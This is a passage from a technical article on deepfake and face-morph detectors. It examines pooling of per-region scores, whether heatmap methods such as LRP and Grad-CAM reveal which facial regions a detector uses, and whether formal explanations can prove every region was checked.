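L_cls is the classification loss. L_ent penalises masks that are all zero or all one, L_real pushes the scores towards 0 on genuine images, and L_fake pushes them towards 1 on fakes. Reddy and Das report that without L_real and L_fake, the mask collapses and the weighted average equals the plain average.

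None of these terms specifies where the forgery is. Even so, the average mask for eye-only swaps was highest around the eyes, and it spread as the swapped region grew. These masks are averaged over many test images, so they don't show how often the mask for an individual photograph is right.

MaskNet's scores are also less separate than they seem. CLIP's layers mix information between patches before MaskNet receives the lists, so the numbers for a mouth patch may already reflect the eyes. The shortened Xception network and the crops in *Look Closer* limit this mixing much more strictly.

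### Did the mask help with small forgeries?

Removing the mask's guidance lowered accuracy on the benchmark from 76.1% to 60.7%, and Reddy and Das conclude that detecting region-level forgeries requires locating them. But the AUC fell only from 0.861 to 0.850, as it did when they removed the weighted average, so a badly placed threshold is again the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

A rough calculation supports this reading. If the scores of genuine and forged images follow two bell curves of equal width, and half of the images are genuine, the best threshold gives an accuracy of about 77% for an AUC of 0.850 and about 78% for an AUC of 0.861. A better threshold might therefore have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

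Replacing the graded mask with an on-or-off one gave an AUC of 0.851. This change also lowered AUC by about 0.06 on DF40, which contains no region-level swaps, as did removing the mask's guidance or either average. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the mask is especially important for small forgeries.

The full detector is also much less accurate when the forgery is small. On swaps made with BlendFace, the hardest program in the benchmark, the version with more retrained layers has an AUC of 0.96 for full faces but only 0.77 for the eyes, 0.78 for the nose and 0.77 for the mouth. ProDet, which has no such mask, matches it on full faces and scores higher on the three regions, at 0.82, 0.86 and 0.84. Over the whole benchmark, ProDet has an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for the two versions of the mask-guided detector.

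### The price of many separate verdicts

The simplest way to turn separate answers into region coverage is to raise an alarm if any region looks forged. If each of n regions has an independent false-alarm rate p, the rate for the whole image is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each patch independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a detector that flags an image when any patch triggers an alarm would flag 14.9% of genuine photographs with 16 patches and 92.4% with 256. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each patch needs a stricter threshold, which makes the detector more likely to miss forgeries.

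The last column of the table shows how much this reduces detection in a made-up case. Genuine regions have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One region is forged, and its score is 3 higher on average. The threshold keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole image at 1%.

| Regions judged | False-alarm rate at 1% per region | Rate per region for 1% overall | Detection rate with one forged region |
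|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 75% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% | 58% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.063% | 42% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 0.0039% | 18% |

The trace in the forged region is equally strong in every row. Dividing a face into four parts is therefore much less demanding than dividing it into 256 patches, as long as the forgery is still easy to recognise within the larger part. A large region would dilute a small forged spot, so the best size depends on the forgeries the operator expects.

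### Maximum, average or learned pooling

Pooling combines the separate scores. Raising an alarm if any patch's score exceeds the threshold is the same as using the maximum score. Averaging the scores cancels much of the random variation between patches but dilutes the effect of a small forgery. The next table continues the example with 256 patches and a 1% overall false alarm rate.

| Forgery | Detection rate, maximum | Detection rate, average |
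|---|---|---|
| One patch, score raised by 3 | 18% | 2% |
| Ten patches, scores raised by 3 | 85% | 33% |
| All patches, scores raised by 0.3 | 3% | 99% |

The median edit in the inpainting tests by Nebioglu and colleagues covers about ten patches. Taking the maximum works much better than averaging for an edit of that size, but averaging works better for a faint trace across the whole picture.

A third option is to train a final layer to combine the scores. Schwarcz and Chellappa compared all three methods by training on one forgery program and testing on others. The mean AUC was 0.58 for both the average and the maximum, and 0.56 for the learned layer. They suggest that the learned layer may give more weight to certain parts in a way that doesn't carry over to other programs. All of these scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the comparison did not separately test forgeries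 confined to one part, where taking the maximum should help most.

Learned pooling can also bring back the original problem. A final layer trained only on genuine images and complete forgeries may rely on the eye classifier and give the mouth classifier little weight, even if the mouth classifier is accurate. The final layer therefore needs to be trained on partial forgeries too.

### When patches make the same mistakes

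A detector's errors on different patches are rarely independent, because poor lighting, blur and compression can affect a whole photograph. Uddin and colleagues show two genuine video frames that their detector labelled fake, with scores of 0.87 and 0.96, and they attribute these errors mainly to low light and blur.

If all 256 patches always gave false alarms together, a rate of 1% per patch would mean a rate of 1% for the image, compared with 92.4% if the patches were independent. If the patches formed 16 independent blocks, and those within each block always gave false alarms together, the image's rate would be 14.9%. A threshold calculated for independent patches may therefore be stricter than necessary. It still keeps the image's rate below 1%, because that rate can never exceed the sum of the patch rates, which is 256 times 0.0039%.

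A developer can find a better threshold by running the detector on many genuine photographs and recording the highest patch score in each. Setting the threshold so that 1% of these maxima exceed it accounts for the correlation between patch scores. The threshold holds only for photographs of similar quality, so a new camera or stronger compression could raise the false-alarm rate sharply.

Correlation between patches makes averaging less effective. If the patches are independent, the average of 256 scores has a standard deviation of 0.06. If every pair of patches has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to √(0.1 + 0.9/256), or about 0.32. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate for the faint trace that covers the whole picture then drops from 99% to 8%.

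In *Look Closer*, mean accuracy on a collection of generated images rose from 87.3% with one crop to 92.5% with 16 and 93.0% with 64, then fell to 92.7% with 256. Correlated errors would make accuracy level off like this, although the paper does not measure them.

### What separate verdicts cannot detect

Some forgeries show only in the relation between regions. A face with one brown eye and one blue eye is suspicious, although either eye would look normal alone. Suppose that genuine faces always have matching eyes and that a detector adds a score for the left eye, L, to a score for the right eye, R. Whatever the scores are,

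(L_brown + R_blue) + (L_blue + R_brown) = (L_brown + R_brown) + (L_blue + R_blue)

If both mismatched faces exceed the threshold, at least one matching face must too, so the detector can't flag every mismatch without also flagging some genuine faces. Using the maximum has the same limitation, because a brown left eye that triggers the alarm in a mismatched face also triggers it in a face with two brown eyes.

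Uddin and colleagues describe older detectors that used relations between regions, including one that compared the colours of the two eyes and another that used the head's three-dimensional pose. A detector that judges each region separately could also miss a mouth copied from a genuine photograph of someone else, because every region is genuine and only the combination is false.

This limit may explain why all four part networks had a lower AUC than the whole-face network on DFDC. Schwarcz and Chellappa suggest that some forgeries in that dataset require a more global view. But the part networks were also much shallower, so missing context may not be the only cause.

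### Combining local and global evidence

Face2Parts, a detector that Uddin and colleagues published in March 2026, uses CLIP to encode the complete frame, the face, each eye, the nose and the lips separately. An attention layer weights the six results, and a final classifier gives one verdict. Training brings images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. The table shows the single-frame AUC for different inputs when the detector is trained and tested on the same collection.

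| Input | Deepfakes part of FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| Frame only | 0.850 | 0.736 |
| Face only | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Eyes, nose and lips | 0.871 | 0.746 |
| Face and its parts | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| Frame, face and parts | 0.993 | 0.977 |

The parts do much worse than the whole face, but adding them to the face still improves detection. Their low score doesn't mean that they contain little evidence, since Schwarcz and Chellappa obtained AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97 from single parts on the same subset of FaceForensics++. They trained networks specifically for those parts, whereas Face2Parts appears to use CLIP's general features without retraining the model.

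The combination usually helped on datasets it wasn't trained on, too. After training on FaceForensics++, the version with the largest CLIP model had a higher single-frame AUC than the face alone, rising from 0.742 to 0.786 on Celeb-DF and from 0.716 to 0.770 on DFDC. Exceptions included a small drop on an older version of Celeb-DF with another CLIP model.

Most of these collections contain complete face swaps, so the results support combining local and global evidence to improve accuracy in general. They are weaker evidence about whether the detector checks every region. Face2Parts receives the lips as a separate input, but its attention layer and classifier could still learn to give them little weight.

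A detector could preserve local evidence by setting separate thresholds for the highest patch score and the average, and raising an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. In the example with 256 independent patches, such a detector would still catch at least 76% of the ten-patch forgeries and about 99% of those with a faint trace everywhere if the 1% false-alarm rate were split equally between the two thresholds. Face2Parts and the mask-guided network instead pass their local and global evidence through a learned classifier, so only tests with forgeries in single regions can show whether the classifier uses every region.

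## Do heatmaps show which regions a detector used?

None of the common heatmap methods directly measures whether the detector would have flagged the image if a particular region had been forged. In the 2018 morph experiment, the network that detected the most one-region morphs also had the most misleading heatmaps. When only the left eye was forged, 98% of the relevance was on the intact right eye.

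### What occlusion, Grad-CAM and LRP compute

Occlusion covers a region, for example with grey or random pixels, and records how much the attack score drops. The patch effects that Yang and colleagues measured are a form of occlusion and have the same problems, because covered areas look unnatural and the evidence in different regions can be redundant.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of activations that shows where in the image the network found a certain pattern. If S is the attack score and A_k is feature map k, the method calculates

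weight_k = average of ∂S/∂A_k over all cells of the grid

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k weight_k × A_k)

Suppose there are two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the method replaces with 0. The method then enlarges the grid of cells to the size of the photograph, so the heatmap can only mark coarse areas.

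Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik) × R_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that neuron k has already received.

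Suppose two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a score of 4, so they receive relevances of 3 and 1. The first neuron's activation of 2 is the sum of 4 from one pixel and −2 from another. Those pixels receive relevances of (4/2) × 3 = 6 and (−2/2) × 3 = −3, which add up to the neuron's relevance of 3.

The conservation property means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. It holds exactly if the network has no bias terms, which would absorb some of the relevance. Even when it holds, changing a pixel would not necessarily change the score by that pixel's relevance.

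Researchers usually combine several variants of the rule. Seibold and colleagues used the epsilon rule for the last layers of their morph detectors. It adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. For most of the convolutional layers, they used the alpha-beta rule, which distributes positive and negative contributions separately and gives the positive ones twice the weight. In the first layer, they spread each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs.

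### The heatmaps of the 2018 morph detectors

Seibold and colleagues applied LRP to partial morphs. They included an image only if the network labelled it a morph or gave that label a probability of at least 10%, because otherwise there was little relevance to distribute. Some neurons are active for every face, so the researchers subtracted each pixel's average relevance. They then discarded negative relevance, which counts against the "morph" label.

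The table gives the forged region's share of the remaining relevance. The shares for the four regions add up to one, so they exclude relevance on the cheeks or elsewhere.

| Forged region | Naive | One-region | Mixed-region | Region-naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Right eye | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Nose | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Mouth | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

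The naive network caught fewer morphs of the nose and mouth than of the eyes, and less of the relevance was on the forged region in those cases. When only the mouth was forged, the two genuine eyes received 61% of the relevance. The mixed-region network shows the same pattern for mouth morphs, which it detected least often and for which 41% of the relevance was on the genuine nose. These three columns might suggest that a heatmap shows which regions a detector has learned to use.

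The results in the last column contradict that. The region-naming network had the highest detection rate for every region, yet its heatmaps put almost no relevance on a forged eye. When either eye was forged, the other received a relevance of 0.98. When the nose was forged, most of the relevance was on the mouth, and vice versa. An inspector who used these maps to find the forgery would usually examine the wrong part of the face.

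### How a genuine eye can get all the relevance

Seibold and colleagues imagine two neurons to illustrate how the region-naming network might compare regions. One responds strongly when the left eye looks like that of a white man in his late twenties, and the other does the same for the right eye. A morphing trace makes one eye fit this description less well. A third neuron subtracts one response from the other and becomes active if they differ.

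Suppose the intact right eye has a fit of 1 and the forged left eye a fit of 0.2. The comparing neuron calculates

max(0, right-eye fit − left-eye fit) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

and this raises the alarm. Basic LRP gives the intact eye a relevance of +1 and the forged eye −0.2, which add up to 0.8 as conservation requires. After the researchers' processing step removes negative relevance, the intact eye has all of it. Yet the alarm depends on the forgery. If someone restored the left eye to a fit of 1, the result would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the alarm would stop.

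Other methods can be applied to the same neuron. The table assumes that a covered eye has a fit of 0 and that, for Grad-CAM, each eye has its own feature map with two cells.

| Method | Intact right eye | Forged left eye |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 1 | −0.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0 |
| Size of the gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Drop after swapping in a genuine eye | 0 | 0.8 |

Occlusion fails in the same way as LRP. Covering the forged eye makes the two eyes differ more, which strengthens the alarm, while covering the intact eye stops it. Grad-CAM also marks only the intact eye. If both eyes shared one feature map, their gradients of +1 and −1 would average to zero and the Grad-CAM map would be blank. The size of the gradient does show that both eyes affect the detector's output. Only swapping in a genuine version of the forged eye identifies it as forged, and that requires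 having such a version.

The researchers offer the comparing neuron as one possible explanation for the maps, but they did not locate it in the network. In one example that fits this explanation, they forged every region but one, and the forged regions received almost no relevance while the genuine region received a lot. They conclude that a lack of relevance can itself indicate that a region is important.

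The naive network's heatmaps are therefore hard to interpret too. Low relevance on a forged mouth could mean that the network has learned little about mouths, or that it uses the mouth in a comparison. The network's low detection rates and its weak single neurons near the mouth make the first explanation more likely, but the heatmap alone could not have shown which was correct.

### Focused LRP

In 2021, Seibold and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a method called Focused LRP, which starts the calculation from neurons that respond to traces of morphing. This skips the layers that combine features into a verdict, where the detector probably compares regions.

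The researchers used VGG-A, a network that turns a face into a 7 by 7 grid with 512 neurons at each position. For each position, they chose the neuron that was more active on morphs and best separated them from genuine photographs in the training data, which gave them 49 neurons. To explain an image, they set each neuron's starting relevance according to its activation on that image, then used the ordinary LRP rules to trace that relevance back to the pixels.

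To test the method, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels in each detected morph with pixels from one of the genuine photographs used to make it. They smoothed the borders and recorded how the network's decision changed as they replaced more pixels. Using genuine pixels avoids the unnatural faces that grey or noise would produce.

Replacing the pixels chosen by maps based on the size of the gradient changed the verdicts most, followed by those chosen by Focused LRP and then ordinary LRP. One possible reason, shown in the example with two eyes, is that the gradient marks both eyes while LRP mainly marks the one that is already genuine. Replacing the pixels chosen by Focused LRP reduced the activity of the 49 selected neurons most, which is unsurprising because the method starts from those neurons.

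The researchers argue that marking traces of morphing is more useful to a human inspector than finding the pixels that would change the verdict. They show three morphs that the network had labelled genuine, in which Focused LRP still highlighted visible traces. These maps would help an inspector, but they also show that the method doesn't explain the verdict, because the network's features had responded to the traces and it still labelled the images genuine. A bright area around the mouth in a Focused LRP map therefore doesn't show that the detector would flag a forged mouth.

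### Feature Focus

Focused LRP depends on finding neurons that respond to morphing traces, and a network may not have suitable ones at every position. In the region-naming network, the neurons that responded to genuine faces separated the two classes better than those that responded to morphs. In *Feature Focus*, Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021) therefore trained a detector to have suitable neurons at every position.

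They reduced the 512 neurons at each position to two, one that should be active on morphs and one that should be active on genuine faces. They also removed the large layers that normally follow, so the verdict comes from a single layer connected to the two 7 by 7 maps. Training combines the ordinary classification loss with a separate loss for every position, averaged over each map. For a neuron in the morph map with activation f, which can't be negative, the loss is

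- log(1 + e^(−f)) if the image is a morph,
- log 2 − log(1 + e^(−f)) if it is genuine.

An inactive neuron has a loss of 0.69 on a morph and zero on a genuine face. A neuron with an activation of 3 has a loss of 0.05 on a morph and 0.64 on a genuine face. Training therefore pushes the neurons near the mouth to respond to morphs even when the eyes are already enough to classify the image, much as patch-wise supervision does for each crop. The regions are not fully separated, because each neuron receives information from a fairly large part of the face.

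Feature Focus had an EER of 0.6%, less than half that of the naive and region-naming networks. An Xception network trained on the same task had an EER of 1.5%. Each neuron in Feature Focus's morph map had an EER between 2.2% and 10.2% when used alone.

The researchers then removed a narrow strip along the border of each heatmap and values below 5% of the maximum, and measured the share of the remaining relevance that was on the forged region. The table shows the average share for morphs of a single region.

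| Forged region | Naive, LRP | Naive, Focused LRP | Region-naming, LRP | Region-naming, Focused LRP | Feature Focus, LRP | Feature Focus, Focused LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 74.1% | 76.7% | 8.8% | 53.6% | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| Right eye | 78.9% | 86.1% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Nose | 36.7% | 71.4% | 5.3% | 40.5% | 57.4% | 85.2% |
| Mouth | 18.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 48.2% | 16.6% | 83.3% |

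Focused LRP did better than LRP for all three networks, and much better for the region-naming network. But only Focused LRP combined with Feature Focus put most of the relevance on the forged region in every row. Seibold and colleagues report that this combination assigned 94% of relevance correctly on average across all 15 possible combinations of forged regions. These include morphs with all four regions forged, which leave much less room for error. The average for single regions is 86%.

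With the same detector and the same images, 83.3% of the relevance is on the forged mouth if the calculation starts from the features, but only 16.6% if it starts from the verdict. The features do respond to the forged mouth. The verdict may depend little on that response, or ordinary LRP may be misleading here, as it was for the region-naming network.

Detection rates on partial morphs could help decide between these explanations, but the article does not report any. Feature Focus was trained on genuine photographs and complete morphs, so, as with naive training, evidence from genuine eyes could still outweigh evidence from a forged mouth in its final layer. The 83.3% is good evidence that Focused LRP can locate a forged mouth with this detector, but it does not measure how often the detector would flag the image as a morph.

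The Xception network was about as accurate as the naive network, but ordinary LRP put only 3.8% of the relevance on a forged mouth. Without detection rates, we can't tell whether the network failed to use the mouth region or ordinary LRP was poorly suited to the network.

### Attention maps in newer detectors

Many recent detectors are transformers, which use attention weights to combine information from different patches. These weights are easy to display as a heatmap, but each one is only a patch's share of an average. A patch's effect on the score also depends on the value being averaged and on what the network does afterwards. Suppose an eye patch has a weight of 0.9 and a value that would add 0 to the attack score at full weight, while a mouth patch has a weight of 0.1 and a value that would add 5. The heatmap is brightest at the eye, but the whole contribution of 0.5 comes from the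 mouth.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a long dispute about whether attention explains the output of language models. One group found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients or with the effect of removing a word, and that very different weights could give almost the same output. Critics replied that the group had changed the weights separately for each text, which does not produce a working model with different attention. When the critics trained complete models to have different attention, the weights could not move as far from the originals. The critics still did not regard attention as the one true explanation. These experiments used text, so they can't show how well attention maps work for forged faces.

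Morph researchers have begun to use such maps anyway. *Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Ivanovska and Štruc, 2026) tested whether 19 general models that accept both images and text could tell if a face was a morph. The best, LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B, had an average EER of 2.75% without any training on morphs, lower than the specialised detectors in the comparison. The researchers then asked it to describe the visual cues for its decisions, compared its answers with attention maps from its image encoder, and reported a strong correlation.

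They illustrate this with three pictures: a genuine face, a conventional morph and a morph from an image generator. The morphs were complete, so there was no known forged region to check the maps against. The written explanations are not very consistent either. They list symmetrical eyebrows among the natural features of the genuine face, but give high symmetry as a reason to suspect the generated morph.

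The maps show attention weights from the image encoder, which in LLaVA models processes the picture before the language model combines it with the question. These weights would be the same if the question were about the person's hair, so they can't show which regions led to the answer about morphing.

When the prompt told models to examine the eyes, nose, mouth and face boundary, small and medium-sized models generally became less accurate, while most large models improved.

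Reddy and Das, by contrast, could compare their detector's average masks with known forged regions, which is better evidence than three examples without a reference. As with Focused LRP, though, a detector can mark the right region without flagging the image as forged.

### Sanity checks

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the detector learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

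Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained network.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in the map after several parts of the network were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the epsilon version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. They did not test LRP itself, and the morph detectors used other LRP rules in most layers, so the results are only a reason for caution about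 the 2018 morph heatmaps.

Judging heatmaps by eye is especially unreliable for portraits. The strongest edges in an aligned face are around the eyes, nostrils and mouth, which are also where people expect to find traces of morphing. An edge detector could therefore produce a plausible heatmap for almost any portrait.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned what it proves when a method fails the check by producing similar maps for a trained network and a random one. The similarity may result from the choice of task. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a sensible map will highlight the digit for either network. They therefore designed tasks in which the relevant area was known and a random network would not be expected to favour it. In one, each picture contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only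 the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The plain gradient also passed.

Their experiments covered only those two methods. Chaszczewicz similarly holds that a failed check reveals something about a particular combination of method, network and task. Yona and Greenfeld add that the checks may be too weak to help choose between methods, since both methods they tested could pass. A pass shows that a map depends on the trained network. Grad-CAM passed the original checks, yet in the example with two eyes it marks only the intact eye.

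Partial morphs resemble Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks because the researchers know where the forgery is. But the baboon had no connection with the label, so a correct map should leave it out. A genuine eye can help a detector judge a forged one, so relevance on the genuine eye is not necessarily an error in the map, though it becomes one if someone reads the map as showing where the forgery is.

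Heatmaps are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, since an attacker can alter a map while the detector's prediction stays the same.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for a large family of methods, including two popular ones called SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods compare the image with a baseline, which may be a black picture or a collection of other images. The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

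- A method is complete if its values add up to the score for the image minus the average score for the baseline.
- It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function.

A drawback of completeness is that it makes the heatmap values depend on the detector's output at a baseline that may be very different from the image. In a one-pixel image, for example one with a brightness of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness alone determines the pixel's heatmap value.

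| How the score depends on brightness | Attribution | Change in score if brightness falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 at half brightness, then stays there | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at half brightness, then returns to 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but only the second responds to a small change in the pixel. The third has an attribution of zero but responds the most.

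The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both, so a user who knows only the attribution can't reliably tell whether the score responds to the feature.

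Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both quantities describe the worst case over all models with the given behaviour. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of recognising any model that responds to the feature, there are unresponsive models it has no more than about a 20% chance of identifying correctly. Someone who ignored the heatmap and called 80% of models responsive at random would do equally well. The researchers also extend the result from single features to groups of features, which is what matters for a region such as the mouth.

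Some of these heatmaps may still be right, because trained detectors are a small part of the set of possible models and might be favourable cases. The researchers therefore also tested trained networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in one feature. On image data, the gradient and two other local methods did no better. Those tests changed individual pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about whole face regions.

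LRP's relevances can add up to the score, which is similar to completeness. But the theorems do not directly cover LRP, because they concern methods whose result depends only on the model's scores, the baseline and the image. LRP has no baseline, and it also depends on the network's internal weights, so two networks with identical scores for every image can have different LRP maps.

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and Integrated Gradients is complete and linear. But doubling every input to such a network doubles its score, so these networks can't represent all the functions that the theorem requires. The morph heatmaps of 2018 and 2021 are further from the definition, because the researchers used other rules and then removed part of the relevance. The comparing neuron and the measured results are therefore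 the reasons not to read those maps as a record of the regions used.

The theorems help explain why the choice of baseline matters. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. If the baseline has a fit of 0 for each eye, the method gives the intact eye +1 and the forged eye −0.2, the same scores as LRP. If the baseline is a genuine face with a fit of 1 for each eye, it gives the intact eye 0 and the forged eye 0.8. An officer with a suspect passport photograph does not have the genuine face that a researcher who made the morph could use as a baseline.

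Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating what one wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs changed to test it. To find out whether a detector uses the mouth, a developer can put forged mouths into many genuine photographs and count how many the detector flags. This test covers only the forgeries the developer tried, whereas formal explanations are meant to provide a guarantee for every change in a stated domain.

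## Can an explanation prove that every relevant region was checked?

A formal explanation comes with a proof that covers every image in a stated set, including images nobody has made. It can prove that a detector did not check a region, but not that the detector would flag every forgery in a region. Verification programs can sometimes prove the second claim directly, but only for small networks and for forgeries that someone can describe mathematically.

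To state the claim, let x be a genuine photograph and D(x) the detector's label for it. For each region r, let M_r(x) be the set of all versions of x in which someone has manipulated r in one of the ways in the stated class and left everything else alone. The detector has region coverage on this photograph if

D(x′) = "attack" for every relevant region r and every x′ in M_r(x)

If a photograph has four regions and each could be forged in a thousand ways, the claim that the detector checks every region covers 4,000 forged images. The claim is false if the detector labels even one of them "genuine". To establish coverage in general, the claim must also hold for every genuine photograph the detector might receive. A heatmap only scores the parts of one observed image.

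### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines explanations in terms of features, which can be single pixels or whole regions, and a domain, which is the set of images that the explanation has to account for. If F is the set of all features and x_S is the content of x in the features S, then

- S is a sufficient explanation if, for every x′ in the domain, x′_S = x_S implies D(x′) = D(x).
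- S is a contrastive explanation if some x′ in the domain has the same content as x everywhere outside S, but D(x′) ≠ D(x).

If the eyes and nose form a sufficient explanation, the label stays the same however the rest of the image varies within what the domain allows. If the mouth is a contrastive explanation, at least one change to the mouth alone changes the label. The complete image is always a sufficient explanation, so researchers look for minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

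Sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other. For example, changing only the mouth can flip the label if and only if the mouth overlaps with every sufficient explanation. If some sufficient explanation lies entirely outside the mouth, changing the mouth leaves that explanation intact, so the label can't change. Conversely, if no change to the mouth can flip the label, then everything outside the mouth is a sufficient explanation that doesn't overlap with the mouth.

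Marques-Silva gives the corresponding result for minimal explanations. A set of features is a minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive explanation. The same holds with "sufficient" and "contrastive" swapped.

### A detector that ignores the mouth

Suppose a detector measures the strength of forgery traces in the eyes, nose and mouth, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if the value for the eyes or nose exceeds 0.5, and never uses the mouth measurement. A genuine photograph has values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the detector labels it "genuine". The domain allows any value from 0 to 1 in each region.

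Holding only the eyes fixed is not sufficient for the label "genuine", because a forged nose would raise the alarm. Holding only the nose fixed is not sufficient either, because forged eyes would raise it. With both fixed, the label stays "genuine" for any mouth value from 0 to 1. The eyes and nose are therefore a sufficient explanation, which proves that no mouth in the domain could have raised an alarm on this photograph. An officer who receives this explanation knows that the verdict is no evidence about the mouth.

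The proof applies to only one photograph. Another detector might add the three values and raise an alarm if the total is above 1.5. On a photograph with 0.1 for the eyes and 0.2 for the nose, a forged mouth can bring the total only to 1.3, so the detector can't flag the photograph. On a photograph with 0.3 for both, the same mouth could bring the total to 1.6 and trigger an alarm.

In such cases, heatmaps can give more weight to irrelevant regions than to relevant ones. Marques-Silva describes a small model with three features in which the value of the first feature alone guarantees the prediction. The exact SHAP score of that feature is 0, while the other two score −0.0625 and −0.25, although neither belongs to any minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

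Explanations of "attack" verdicts need to be read differently, because they can omit regions that the detector checks. Suppose a detector flags any photograph with at least one forged region, and it receives a complete morph. The forged eyes alone are a sufficient explanation, because the label stays "attack" whatever the nose and mouth contain. The forged mouth alone is also sufficient. A program that returned only the eyes would be correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the detector ignores mouths.

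An explanation consisting only of the forged mouth would be more informative, because it would prove that the detector flags that exact mouth in any surroundings the domain allows. But region coverage requires the detector to flag every forged mouth in the class when the surroundings are genuine, which this explanation would not prove.

### Why a flipped verdict does not prove coverage

If the mouth overlaps with every sufficient explanation of a "genuine" verdict, some change to the mouth would raise an alarm. But the definitions don't establish that the detector checks the mouth. Marques-Silva does not discuss forgery detectors or region coverage.

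A contrastive explanation requires only one image that the detector labels differently, whereas coverage requires the detector to label every forgery in the class correctly. Even a greyscale patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can have more than 10^240 different contents, and the patch is a contrastive explanation if just one of them makes the detector raise an alarm.

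The content that triggers the detector also need not look like a forgery. Marques-Silva proves that a set of features is a contrastive explanation exactly when there is an adversarial example that changes only those features, provided that both definitions allow the same changes. If noise easily changes a network's output, the network therefore has contrastive explanations almost everywhere.

Suppose a detector adds up weighted pixel values and raises an alarm when the total is above 0. The mouth covers 2,500 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and their weights are 0.01 or −0.01 in an irregular pattern. A genuine photograph scores −0.4. Someone then adds 0.02 to each mouth pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from each one with a negative weight. This faint noise adds 2,500 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.5 to the score, which becomes 0.1 and triggers the alarm.

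A forged mouth might change every pixel by 0.1, five times as much, but in a pattern unrelated to the weights. Most of the pixels' contributions to the score then cancel, so it typically moves by only about √2,500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.05. The detector still labels the photograph "genuine", so it fails to catch forged mouths even though the mouth is a contrastive explanation.

Counting how often regions appear in explanations can also mislead. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation and necessary if it belongs to all of them. The table compares three detectors on a genuine photograph, treating each region as one feature.

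| Detector raises an alarm if | Minimal sufficient explanations of "genuine" | Minimal contrastive explanations | Can a forged mouth alone raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eyes or nose look forged | Eyes and nose | Eyes; nose | No |
| At least two regions look forged | Any two regions | Any two regions | No |
| Any region looks forged | All three regions | Eyes; nose; mouth | Yes |

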